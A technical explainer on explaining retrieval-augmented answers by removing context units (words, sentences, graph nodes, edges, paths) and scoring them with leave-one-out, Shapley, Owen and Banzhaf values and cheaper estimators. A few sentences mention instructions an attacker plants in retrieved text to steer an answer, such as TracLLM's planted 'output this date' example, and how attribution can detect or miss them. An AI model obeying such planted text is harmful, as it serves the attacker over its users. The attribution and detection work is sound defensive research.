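# Explaining Retrieval-Augmented Answers by Removing Evidence: Words, Sentences, Graph Nodes and Edges

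## How removing retrieved evidence explains an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages or facts that a search step has retrieved for it. This gives the model access to documents outside its training data but does not show which passages it used. An answer may depend on one sentence out of forty, or on several combined. It may also not depend on the passages at all, since a model can state what it learned in training (its parametric memory).

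One way to find out which retrieved material affects an answer is to remove a piece of it, ask the question again, and see how the answer changes. The pieces can be words, sentences or whole documents. If the material comes from a graph, they can be entities, relations or chains of relations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used removal to help check the statements in an answer and to find passages that an attacker had planted to steer it.

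### From question to answer

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical RAG system. Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into chunks and stores each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. When a question comes in, a retriever turns it into a vector too and fetches the closest chunks. The system puts these chunks into the prompt as context, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer from this prompt.

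Suppose someone asks where the designer of the Varn Bridge grew up. The bridge is an invention, so no model has any memory of it. The retriever returns a passage of three sentences:

1. Ida Lund designed the Varn Bridge.
2. Ida Lund grew up in Bergen.
3. Per Holm, who built the bridge, grew up in Malmö.

The generator answers: "Ida Lund grew up in Bergen."

### When the facts come from a graph

In GraphRAG, the context comes from a knowledge graph, whose nodes are entities and whose labelled edges are relations between them. Each fact in the graph is a triple, made up of two entities and the relation that links them. Human editors build some graphs, but many GraphRAG systems use a language model to build the graph from ordinary documents. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), the Microsoft paper whose system is also named GraphRAG, gives the example of a news item about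 NeoChip, a chipmaker that a firm called Quantum Systems bought in 2016. The model extracts the two companies as entities, and an ownership relation between them with a short description. Edge and colleagues class this as a form of summarising, because the text may not state the extracted relation outright.

The passage about the bridge would give four triples:

- (Ida Lund, designed, Varn Bridge)
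- (Ida Lund, grew up in, Bergen)
- (Per Holm, built, Varn Bridge)
- (Per Holm, grew up in, Malmö)

For each question the system retrieves a subgraph, the part of the graph that bears on it. (The original GraphRAG instead answers from summaries of whole clusters of entities.) A language model reads sequences of text, so most systems then write the subgraph out in words. According to the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025), a system can list the triples line by line, much as above, put them into a template such as "The {relation} of {entity 1} is/are: {entity 2}", or have another model turn them into prose. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses the last method to rewrite paths through a medical graph as short paragraphs. A minority of systems instead give the generator a numerical encoding of the graph.

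When the system writes the graph out as text, removing a node or an edge changes the prompt, just as removing a sentence does. The graph determines which words are removed together, but the prompt may also contain text from outside the graph. In *LightRAG* (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains descriptions of entities and relations alongside excerpts from the original documents. If someone deleted the edge between Ida Lund and Bergen but left the excerpts alone, sentence 2 would remain in the prompt. The generator could then answer exactly as before, making the edge look unimportant.

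### Removing a unit and comparing the answers

Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025) describe a four-step procedure in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*. They had already applied it to generators in an earlier system, RAG-Ex. The investigator divides the context into units, removes one whole unit while keeping all the others, has the generator answer from the shortened prompt, and compares this answer with the original. Repeating the last three steps for every unit gives each one a leave-one-out score.

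This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on proprietary systems as well as open ones. It explains only the generator, because the removal happens after retrieval. To explain why the retriever picked a document, Sudhi and colleagues delete the document's words one at a time and measure how far its similarity to the question falls.

*CUE-R* (2026) either removes a piece of evidence, replaces it with a passage on the same topic that does not support the answer, or adds a second copy of it. In this scheme, removal tests whether the evidence was necessary.

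The comparison in the fourth step has to turn two texts into a number, and there are three common ways of doing it.

The crudest way to measure the effect of removing evidence is to check whether the answer changed. Balanos and colleagues do this with multiple-choice medical questions, checking whether the generator picks a different option after the removal. The test needs only the text of the answers. It is harder to apply to free-form answers, because a model can reword a sentence without changing its meaning.

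A graded alternative measures how far the answer's embedding moved. A separate model computes an embedding, the kind of vector that retrievers use, for the old answer and for the new one, and the score is 1 minus their similarity. *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) rates nodes and edges this way. The generator again has to supply only text. However, the score can be low even when the answers differ in a way that matters, because their wording or topic is similar. "Ida Lund grew up in Malmö" differs from the correct answer by only one word, and an embedding model may well place the two sentences near each other.

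The third way leaves the original answer as it is and asks how much less probable it has become. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Write *Q* for the question, *C* for the context, *R* for the original answer and *u* for the unit. The leave-one-out score is then

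score(*u*) = log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *u*, *Q*).

A large positive score means that the answer depended on the removed unit, and a negative score means that the answer became more likely without it. The model only has to rescore the original answer, not generate a new one. Rescoring requires the model's probabilities for a text that the investigator supplies, but many commercial interfaces return only text.

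Faizan and Alharthi (2026) worked under that restriction in *ProvenAI* because their software exposed no token probabilities. They regenerated the answer after each removal and scored mainly how many of its words had changed. They also proved how much such a score can establish when the model always outputs its most probable token. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 0.95, and a different token replaces it after the removal. The original token's probability can now be at most 0.5, or the model would still have chosen it, so the removal lowered that probability by at least 0.45. A changed answer is therefore sound evidence that the removed evidence had influence if the model was initially confident, but an unchanged answer proves little, because a token's probability can fall a long way before another token overtakes it.

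In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared log-probabilities with several text-only measures on summarisation and question answering. Some of the text-only measures produced explanations that closely resembled those from log-probabilities, though the agreement varied with the model and the task.

### The unit removed and the span scored

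Every removal score depends on two independent choices of size. One is the size of the unit removed from the context. The other is the size of the answer span, the part of the answer whose change the investigator measures, which can be a single token, a sentence or the entire answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), for example, combines a large unit with a small span by scoring each retrieved document for its effect on each token of the answer.

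To score a span, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute its probability given the context, the question and the answer text before it. The table gives invented figures for the bridge example, using natural logarithms and treating the words "grew up in" as certain throughout. With the full context, the model gives "Ida Lund" a probability of 0.90 and then "Bergen" 0.95.

| Sentence removed | New answer | Fall for "Ida Lund" | Fall for "Bergen" | Fall for whole answer |
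|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ida Lund designed the Varn Bridge. | unchanged | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 2. Ida Lund grew up in Bergen. | "Ida Lund grew up in Malmö." | 0.00 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 3. Per Holm, who built the bridge, grew up in Malmö. | unchanged | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Without sentence 1, nothing in the remaining evidence identifies the designer, and the probability of "Ida Lund" halves from 0.90 to 0.45. It is still the most probable name, so the answer doesn't change and a flip test would give the sentence a score of zero. The sentence also scores zero if the scored span is "Bergen", but for a different reason. The words "Ida Lund grew up in" come before the city in the answer, and they already supply the name that sentence 1 would have helped to find. Someone who scored only the city could therefore conclude that the designer's identity was irrelevant, even though the question is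 about the designer. Scoring the whole answer captures the sentence's effect but doesn't show which part of the answer it affected.

### What each kind of unit can point to

If the three sentences make up one document, removing it shows only that the answer came from this passage. Removing sentences identifies sentence 2 and, with a suitable span, sentence 1. It cannot separate facts within a sentence, so a high score for sentence 3 would not show whether the generator had used Holm's part in building the bridge or his home town.

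Removing single words gives a more detailed explanation than removing whole sentences. Removing "Bergen" from sentence 2 would probably change the answer, so the word that the answer repeats would get a high score. But this leaves "Ida Lund grew up in", an incomplete sentence of a kind that is rare in training text, and some of the effect may come from the broken grammar. Relations are harder to detect this way. If "grew" is removed, the generator can infer the missing verb, so the word gets a low score even though the answer depends on what the sentence says about Lund and Bergen.

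An edge represents that kind of relation. Removing (Ida Lund, grew up in, Bergen) tests the link between a person and a city. The graph also separates Holm's work on the bridge from his home town, which sentence 3 combines. But the explanation can only point to what the extraction step kept. If the passage had said that Lund "probably" grew up in Bergen, extraction might have dropped the "probably", and removing nodes or edges could not then show that the word affected the answer.

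Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, removing a node also removes all its edges, so removing Ida Lund deletes both her design of the bridge and her home town from the graph. The score shows that she mattered, but not which fact about her did. A path, here the chain from the Varn Bridge through Ida Lund to Bergen, corresponds to the reasoning that the question calls for, but its score doesn't show which link was weak. In this small graph, removing the path deletes the same two triples as removing the node. If the system writes its context as a plain list of triples, the generator receives the same prompt either way, so the two scores must be equal.

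### Faithful, plausible and cited

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer, and plausible if it looks convincing or relevant to a person. The two often coincide. Most readers of the bridge passage would mark sentences 1 and 2 as the evidence, and the invented scores also indicate these two. But Sudhi and colleagues measure plausibility when they compare the units their method ranks highest with those that users marked as important. If a model reached its answer by an odd route, a faithful explanation would look wrong to the users.

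Asking the model to cite its sources takes less work than removing evidence, but a citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. If the model already knows the answer, it can write "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved document because it agrees. The document supports the claim, and the citation looks the same as one from a model that relied on the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations were of this kind. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that all but the smallest of the models tested cited sources about as readily for claims from memory as for claims from the passages.

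Citations and removal scores also provide different information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to make it. Suppose the generator had confused the builder with the designer and answered that the designer of the Varn Bridge grew up in Malmö. No sentence in the passage supports that, so a search for support would find nothing. Removing sentence 3 would make the error disappear, showing that the model had misread that sentence.

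Removal has its own problem in the example of the German capital. If the document that names Berlin is removed, a model will very likely still answer "Berlin". It may have ignored the document both times, or it may have used the document the first time and then relied on its memory or the remark about night-life when the document was gone. The leave-one-out score is close to zero in all these cases.

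## Why a unit's score depends on how the context is divided

Dividing the same text into different units changes the prompt that each removal produces, so the leave-one-out scores usually change too. The size of the change depends on how the units jointly affect the answer, which removing a single unit cannot measure.

Let *N* be the set of all units in the context and *S* any subset of it. *v*(*S*) is the score of the original answer when the prompt contains only the units in *S*. The score is *v*(*N*) with the full context and *v*(∅) with no retrieved material, when the model has only its parametric memory. The total effect of the context is *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). In the examples below, *v* is the probability of the answer, and the figures are invented.

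*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) specifies each of 26 existing explanation methods by three choices. These are how to remove features (for instance, by blanking them out or replacing them with typical values), which model behaviour to measure (such as a predicted probability or an error), and how to summarise the results. The first two choices determine *v*, and the third condenses its many values into one score per unit. The division into units comes before these choices because it determines which selections exist. A text of forty sentences allows more than a trillion selections if each sentence is a unit, but only two if the whole text is one unit.

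### Two ways to summarise the removals

In this notation, the leave-one-out score uses only two values of *v*:

LOO(*u*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *u*).

The question it answers is a narrow one, about a single loss from the full context.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much *v* rises when *u* arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

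φ(*u*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *u*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every selection *S* that does not contain *u*, where |*S*| is the number of units in *S* and *n* is the number of units in the context. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in *S* come before *u*. The score is the part of the total effect credited to *u* when every order of adding the units counts equally.

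Both scores give zero to a unit that never changes *v*, and equal scores to two units that always make the same difference. Only the Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the total effect, a property called efficiency.

### Evidence that repeats itself

Suppose two retrieved sentences both state the fact a question asks for. The answer has a probability of 0.90 with both sentences in the prompt, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.10 with neither. Each sentence has a leave-one-out score of 0.02, because removing it lowers the probability by that amount, so neither appears to matter. If the investigator treats the two sentences as one passage and removes them together, the passage has a score of 0.80.

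The Shapley value of each sentence is 0.40, the average of the 0.78 it adds to the probability when it is added first and the 0.02 it adds when it is added second, since each happens in half of the orders. *PE* (2024), a method for building hierarchies of words, starts from the Shapley formula but replaces it with the leave-one-out difference to save computation, assuming that larger selections already include the contributions of smaller ones. That assumption fails badly for repeated evidence, and here it would give each sentence a score of 0.02 instead of 0.40.

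An attacker can also create the repetition. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the release date of a television season. One text in the context states the date, and another is a planted instruction to output that date. Removing either text leaves the other in place, so leave-one-out can miss both, including the attack.

Facts are repeated in real documents often enough for this to matter. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long PDF documents from a benchmark that marks where the evidence is. For 19.5% of the questions in their test sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document. A human check found copies they had missed, which would put the share closer to 30%. The rate was highest for financial reports, which give the same figure in several statements.

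They then covered the marked location with a grey box and asked four models the questions again, using cases selected because they contained a copy. Between 76% and 94% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had annotated, only 20% to 53% did. The percentages are based on 25 to 32 answers per model. Because of how the cases were selected, they show how large the effect can be when evidence repeats, but not how often it occurs.

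Yuan and colleagues note that removing a fact from one location tests whether that location is necessary, while removing it from every location tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used. They also ran ContextCite, which estimates scores from many random removals. The marked block of text scored about a third as much when its fact had copies as when the fact appeared only once. All the copies together scored about as much as a single unrepeated block, so ContextCite divided the credit much as Shapley values would.

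### Evidence that works only in combination

The opposite case is a chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues ask whether Alice or Charlie is taller, where one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another states that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither text settles the question alone. Suppose the answer has probability 0.90 with both texts, 0.20 with either one, and 0.10 with neither.

Removing either text now lowers the probability by 0.70. The two leave-one-out scores sum to 1.40, although the texts together raise the probability by only 0.80. The sum is too large because most of the effect requires both texts, so removing either one eliminates that part and the sum counts it twice. Each text's Shapley value is again 0.40, the average of the 0.10 it adds when it comes first and the 0.70 it adds when it comes second and completes the chain.

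The table compares the two cases. It also includes one more summary, the rise measured when a unit is added to an empty prompt.

| | Repeated fact | Two-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| *v* with both units | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *v* with either unit alone | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| *v* with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Rise when added to an empty prompt | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.40 | 0.40 |
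| Score of the two merged into one unit | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Shapley values alone cannot distinguish a fact stated twice from two facts that the answer needs together. Comparing a unit's leave-one-out score with the rise it produces when added to an empty prompt does distinguish them. When a fact is repeated, each copy has a large effect alone and almost no effect when the other is present. The pattern is reversed when the answer needs both facts.

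Wang and colleagues use names from game theory for the pure forms of these cases. In an "existence game" the model produces the answer whenever at least one text from a certain set is present, and in a "unanimity game" only when all of them are. They prove that in both games their search method, when used with Shapley values, returns every text in the set if it is allowed to return that many. Texts outside the set never change *v*, so they score exactly zero, and the texts in the set share the whole effect equally. The proof doesn't cover contexts that mix the two forms, such as a chain in which one link appears twice.

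They also found the ordinary average too diluted in practice, because many orders of arrival give little information about a text, so they average only the largest rises, for example the top fifth. With two units, keeping only the larger rise would give each unit 0.78 in the repeated case and 0.70 in the chain. Both units then stand out, but their scores no longer add up to the total effect.

### How merging units can reverse a ranking

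Many users of an explanation look only at which units rank highest, but the ranking can also depend on how the context is divided. For example, a context might have three sentences, A, B and C. Sentence C raises the probability of the answer by 0.30, whatever else is in the prompt. Sentences A and B repeat each other, and having either or both raises the probability by 0.60. The leave-one-out scores are 0.30 for C and zero for A and B, so C ranks first. If A and B form one paragraph and the investigator removes whole paragraphs instead, that paragraph scores 0.60 and C drops to second.

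Shapley values reduce the problem but don't remove it. They give A and B 0.30 each, the same as C. If the context contained a third copy of the repeated fact, each copy would get 0.20 and C would again rank first among sentences, while a paragraph containing all three copies would still get 0.60.

### When scores can be added up

The examples show that a paragraph's score is not always the sum of its sentences' scores. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem for groups of input variables in predictive models. It compares adding up the scores of a group's members with treating each group as a single unit in a smaller game, called the quotient game, and computing new scores. The two methods agree if the model is additive across the groups, meaning its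 output is a sum of separate parts, one for each group.

For Shapley values, this condition allows units to interact freely inside a group. The two repeated sentences have values of 0.40 each, and if nothing outside their passage bears on the same fact, the passage has a value of exactly 0.80. Leave-one-out scores, by contrast, can be added if the units being merged do not affect each other's contributions, regardless of how they interact with the rest of the context.

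The rule fails for Shapley values when documents repeat a fact. Suppose document 1 states a fact once, document 2 states it twice, and any one or more of the three sentences raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. If the units are sentences, each gets 0.27, and the two in document 2 sum to 0.53. If the units are whole documents, each gets 0.40. Document 1's score rises from 0.27 to 0.40, although its text is the same and it is a single unit both times. Its leave-one-out score does not depend on how the investigator divides document 2, because removing document 1 produces the same prompt either way. In this example, that score is zero.

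Another summary, the Banzhaf value, averages the rise over all selections of the other units, with equal weight on each. Covert and colleagues note that when two units merge, the Banzhaf value of the new unit is exactly the sum of the old ones. This exception is limited, because the equality can fail when more than two units merge. In the example with three copies, each sentence has a Banzhaf value of 0.20. Merging two of them gives 0.40, but merging all three gives 0.80 instead of 0.60. The three separate values also sum to less than the total effect of 0.80, because Banzhaf values lack the efficiency property.

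Whether effects are additive also depends on the scale of *v*. Suppose that each of two sentences triples the probability of an answer, from 0.10 with neither to 0.30 with one and 0.90 with both. On the probability scale, removing either sentence lowers *v* by 0.60, and the sum of 1.20 exceeds the total effect of 0.80. On the logarithmic scale, removing either lowers *v* by 1.10, and the sum equals the total effect of 2.20. The effects in the earlier examples are not additive even on the logarithmic scale, where the repeated sentences would score 0.02 each and the links of the chain 1.50 each, against the same total of 2.20.

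Summing scores over the tokens of the answer is much safer than summing them over the tokens of the context. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a context unit's leave-one-out scores or Shapley values for each answer token add up exactly to its score for the whole answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes a value for each pair of context token and response token, then sums over the response and over the tokens of a context sentence. Linearity justifies the sum over the response. The sum over a context sentence is a reasonable summary of its tokens, but it may not equal the value the sentence would get as a unit.

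### Scores that take groups into account

The Owen value modifies the Shapley value for units that belong to groups, such as sentences in documents. It averages over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive together. For a unit *u* in a group *G*,

Ow(*u*) = Σ Σ [ *r*! (*m* − *r* − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ *t*! (*g* − *t* − 1)! / *g*! ] × [ *v*(*Q* and *T* with *u*) − *v*(*Q* and *T*) ].

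There are *m* groups, and *G* has *g* members. The outer sum runs over every selection of *r* other groups, whose units together form *Q*. The inner sum runs over every selection *T* of *t* other members of *G*.

In the example with two documents, the Owen values are 0.40 for the sentence in document 1 and 0.20 for each of the two sentences in document 2. Within each document, these values sum to the document's score. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that this always holds for Owen values but not for Shapley values. An investigator can therefore switch between sentence and document scores without getting contradictory totals, as long as the groups stay fixed.

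Matching totals don't guarantee a good explanation. Miroshnikov and colleagues also discuss the two-step Shapley value, whose totals match too. It first divides what a group achieves alone among its members, then shares the rest of the group's score equally. Suppose one link of the two-step chain is in a document with an irrelevant sentence, and the other link is in a second document. Each document is worth 0.40. The Owen value gives the first link 0.40 and the irrelevant sentence zero. The two-step value gives the link 0.25 and the irrelevant sentence 0.15, even though that sentence has no effect on the answer.

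Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, applied the Owen value to long-document question answering. They score documents first, then the sentences of those documents that contributed significantly, then the words of high-scoring sentences. Earlier hierarchical methods for text could only split each group in two. TextGenSHAP counts only increases in probability, so its scores can sum to more than the total effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also move from larger units to smaller ones. They keep most sentences whole, divide a few into phrases or words, and score the mixture again.

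The top-level scores matter in any such search. If two documents repeat each other, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero, so the search may never reach their contents. Shapley values give each document about half of the effect. Other uses of Owen values are less related to retrieval. *SCAR* (2025) groups the words of a model's own response by grammatical structure, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) divides an image into a car and its background, then divides the car into parts.

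Repeated facts and chains of reasoning often span several documents, so grouping by document is convenient but can split them. Yuan and colleagues instead group every place that states the same fact. In their automatic version, a model writes the fact as a sentence, searches for other places that might contain it, and checks each one. In each of three models, covering all the places found closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked location and covering every annotated copy, though the method located only about 55% of the pages with copies.

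*MaxShapley* (2025) accounts for repeated evidence in its definition of *v*. It splits the answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best rating among the sources present. A second source for the same point then adds little, while a source for a different point adds its full value. Computing *v* this way takes little computation, but it measures how well the sources support the answer, not how removing them affects the generator. It also can't account for chains of evidence. If two sources establish a point only together, each has a low rating alone, so the best rating for that point stays low even when both are present.

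### Nodes, edges and paths

In a graph, units of different sizes overlap because removing a node also removes its edges. Each edge connects two nodes, so removing either node removes the same triple. Nodes therefore share triples, whereas sentences cover a whole document without overlapping.

To see the consequences in the bridge graph, suppose its two triples about Ida Lund form a chain with the values used above, its two triples about Per Holm have no effect, and the prompt is a plain list of triples.

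| Unit removed | Relevant triples lost | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge: Ida Lund, designed, Varn Bridge | 1 | 0.70 |
| Edge: Ida Lund, grew up in, Bergen | 1 | 0.70 |
| Node: Varn Bridge | 1 | 0.70 |
| Node: Ida Lund | 2 | 0.80 |
| Node: Bergen | 1 | 0.70 |
| Path: Varn Bridge to Bergen | 2 | 0.80 |

The two edge scores sum to 1.40 and the three node scores to 2.20, both more than the total effect of 0.80. Part of this excess comes from the chain. The rest comes from the overlap, and it would remain even if the effects of the triples added up, because each triple would still count towards two nodes.

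Shapley values over nodes avoid the double counting. A triple is present only if both of its entities are, so each triple is a case of units that work only in combination. The values are 0.30 for Ida Lund and 0.25 each for the bridge and Bergen, which sum to 0.80. Over edges, the values are 0.40 each. The node values cannot be derived by adding edge values. Owen values need groups that do not overlap, which could be formed by grouping each triple under its first entity, with two triples for Lund and two for Holm. Miroshnikov and colleagues mention earlier work that defines a game directly on a graph, which leads to Owen values applied level by level when the graph is a tree.

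A graph built by a language model may also contain two nodes for one entity, such as "Ida Lund" and "I. Lund". If both carry the same facts, they behave like repeated sentences. Removing either changes little, so the entity looks unimportant, even though merging them would produce one node with a high score. But extraction may have attached the bridge to one name and Bergen to the other. The generator then needs both nodes, and has to connect the two names, to answer the question. Removing either node would change the answer a lot, so each would look essential.

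Repetition can also affect a single link of a path. We can add the triple (Varn Bridge, architect, Ida Lund), which repeats the information that Lund designed the bridge, and assume that the answer appears only if the context links the bridge to Lund and Lund to Bergen. Removing either edge between the bridge and Lund then has no effect, while removing the edge between Lund and Bergen removes the whole effect. Leave-one-out therefore gives the Bergen edge all the importance. The Shapley values are two thirds of the total effect for the Bergen edge and one sixth for each of the others. If the units are paths, the two paths from the bridge to Bergen share the Bergen edge, so removing either path also breaks the other. Each path therefore scores the full effect, even though the context links the bridge to Lund twice.

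## Estimating removal effects with fewer model calls

Smaller units make an explanation more detailed but require more model calls. For a context of *n* units, leave-one-out scores take *n* calls, plus one for the full prompt. Exact Shapley values depend on every subset of units, so they take up to 2ⁿ calls, a number that doubles with each added unit.

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) used a sample in which the average context had about 10 paragraphs, 41 sentences and 1,249 tokens.

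| Unit | Number of units | Calls for leave-one-out | Calls for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| Sentence | 41 | 42 | about 2.2 trillion |
| Token | 1,249 | 1,250 | about 10³⁷⁶ |

Each call also processes nearly the whole context again. Liu and colleagues estimate that leave-one-out takes 2*PTn*(*n* − 1) arithmetic operations, where *P* is the number of model parameters, *T* the number of tokens per unit and *n* the number of units. For a text of fixed length, *T* × *n* is constant, so halving the length of the units roughly doubles the number of operations. A system such as KGRAG-Ex likewise makes one call for each node, edge or path it removes from a graph.

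An estimator can reduce computation by making fewer model calls or doing less work per call. Most of these reductions depend on an assumption about how the units affect the answer.

### Random removals and a linear model

ContextCite splits the context into sentences, its default unit. For each call it removes every sentence with probability 1/2, so a typical prompt contains about half of the context. The model then rescores its original response, which gives a probability *p*. ContextCite converts *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because a linear model can predict any number while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. It then fits a surrogate model:

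predicted log-odds = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is in the prompt and 0 if not. The fitted weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted weights for 98 sentences from only 32 removals. They used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, because many sets of weights would fit the results equally well under ordinary regression. LASSO works here if only a few sentences matter. To check this, they removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and found that usually only a handful changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. If *k* of the *n* units matter, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to *k* log *n*, so a much longer context needs only a few more calls. The same calls can be used for every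 statement in the response.

With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. The test removed the one, three or five top-ranked sentences and measured how far the probability of a statement fell. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes a single sentence, but others can when it removes several.

ContextCite estimates a different quantity. With unlimited random removals and no penalty, each weight would equal the sentence's Banzhaf value on the log-odds scale. This helps when evidence is repeated, but less so as the number of copies grows. About a quarter of the random prompts omit both copies of a fact that appears twice, but only one in 32 omits every copy of a fact that appears five times. In that case, a run of 32 calls has more than a one-in-three chance of never testing the answer without the fact. Cohen-Wang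 and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sentences carry the same information. They suggest holding back a few removals and checking whether the fitted model predicts their effects.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. They give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

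On DROP, a set of reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic, the method's word scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than its sentence scores did on the other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A statement may depend on many words, which would undermine the assumption that few units matter. Words may also depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, which would undermine the assumption that their effects add up.

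### Choosing each removal from earlier results

ContextCite chooses which sentences to remove without using the results of earlier removals. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each result to choose the next prompt. In a bandit problem, a gambler with a limited number of plays must find the slot machines that pay best, dividing the plays between machines that look good and machines the gambler is still unsure about. Here the sentences are the machines and the model calls are the plays, except that each play uses a selection of sentences instead of just one.

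Their method, CAMAB, also assumes that effects add up, but it keeps a range of plausible weights for each sentence. In every round, it draws a weight for each sentence from its range and builds a prompt from the sentences whose drawn weights are positive. It then measures the average log-probability of the tokens in the original response and updates the ranges. Sentences with uncertain weights still appear in some prompts, while those that seem to make the response less likely tend to drop out. Each sentence's score is its average weight after the last round.

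CAMAB's advantage is largest when few calls are allowed. Pan and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the three top-ranked sentences and measuring the fall in average log-probability. With 20 calls, the fall was 0.62 for CAMAB and 0.36 for KernelSHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values. With 40 calls, it was 0.68 for CAMAB, 0.61 for KernelSHAP and 0.59 for ContextCite. With 100 calls, KernelSHAP was slightly ahead, at 0.70 against 0.69. On news summaries, CAMAB and KernelSHAP were almost equal at 40 calls. Overall, Pan and colleagues report that CAMAB needs up to 30% fewer calls.

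They also compared the rankings with the supporting facts that human annotators marked in 200 HotpotQA questions. CAMAB's top sentence was one of these facts in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for KernelSHAP, though this comparison tests only the plausibility of the rankings.

The method can settle on a poor solution if it concentrates too early on sentences that looked useful, so Pan and colleagues recommend it mainly when few model calls are available. Correlations between its weights are weak evidence of which sentences interact, although Pan and colleagues argue that they reveal this. The correlations are computed from which sentences shared a prompt, and the measured probabilities affect them only through the choice of later prompts.

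### Searching from large units to small ones

Searching from large units to small ones, as TextGenSHAP does, also saves calls. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of four sentences each. AttriBoT first removes each paragraph separately and selects, say, the two with the highest scores. It then puts those two in a shorter prompt and removes their eight sentences one at a time. This takes 18 removals instead of 40, and eight of them use the shorter prompt. By the formulas of Liu and colleagues, total computation falls by a factor of 3.75. For very long contexts, the factor approaches the number of sentences per paragraph.

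The search assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, can use paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. A grammar parser finds the phrases, which are at most ten tokens long. In the summarisation tests, MExGen scored the sentences, then split up to three of those that passed a score threshold into phrases. In the question-answering test the passages were short, so it split only the top-scoring sentence, this time into words. Unlike AttriBoT, MExGen keeps the rest of the text in the prompt.

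MExGen can score its units by leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP. For all three, the number of model calls grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME fits a linear model to the results of ten calls per unit, removing at most three units at a time. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over small selections of neighbours at most two positions away, so it cannot detect that a fact is repeated at the other end of the document.

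In the automatic evaluation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text step by step, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means that the method ranked influential text higher. PartitionSHAP, the comparison method, forms its own clusters of tokens. The rows use different models and measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

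| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

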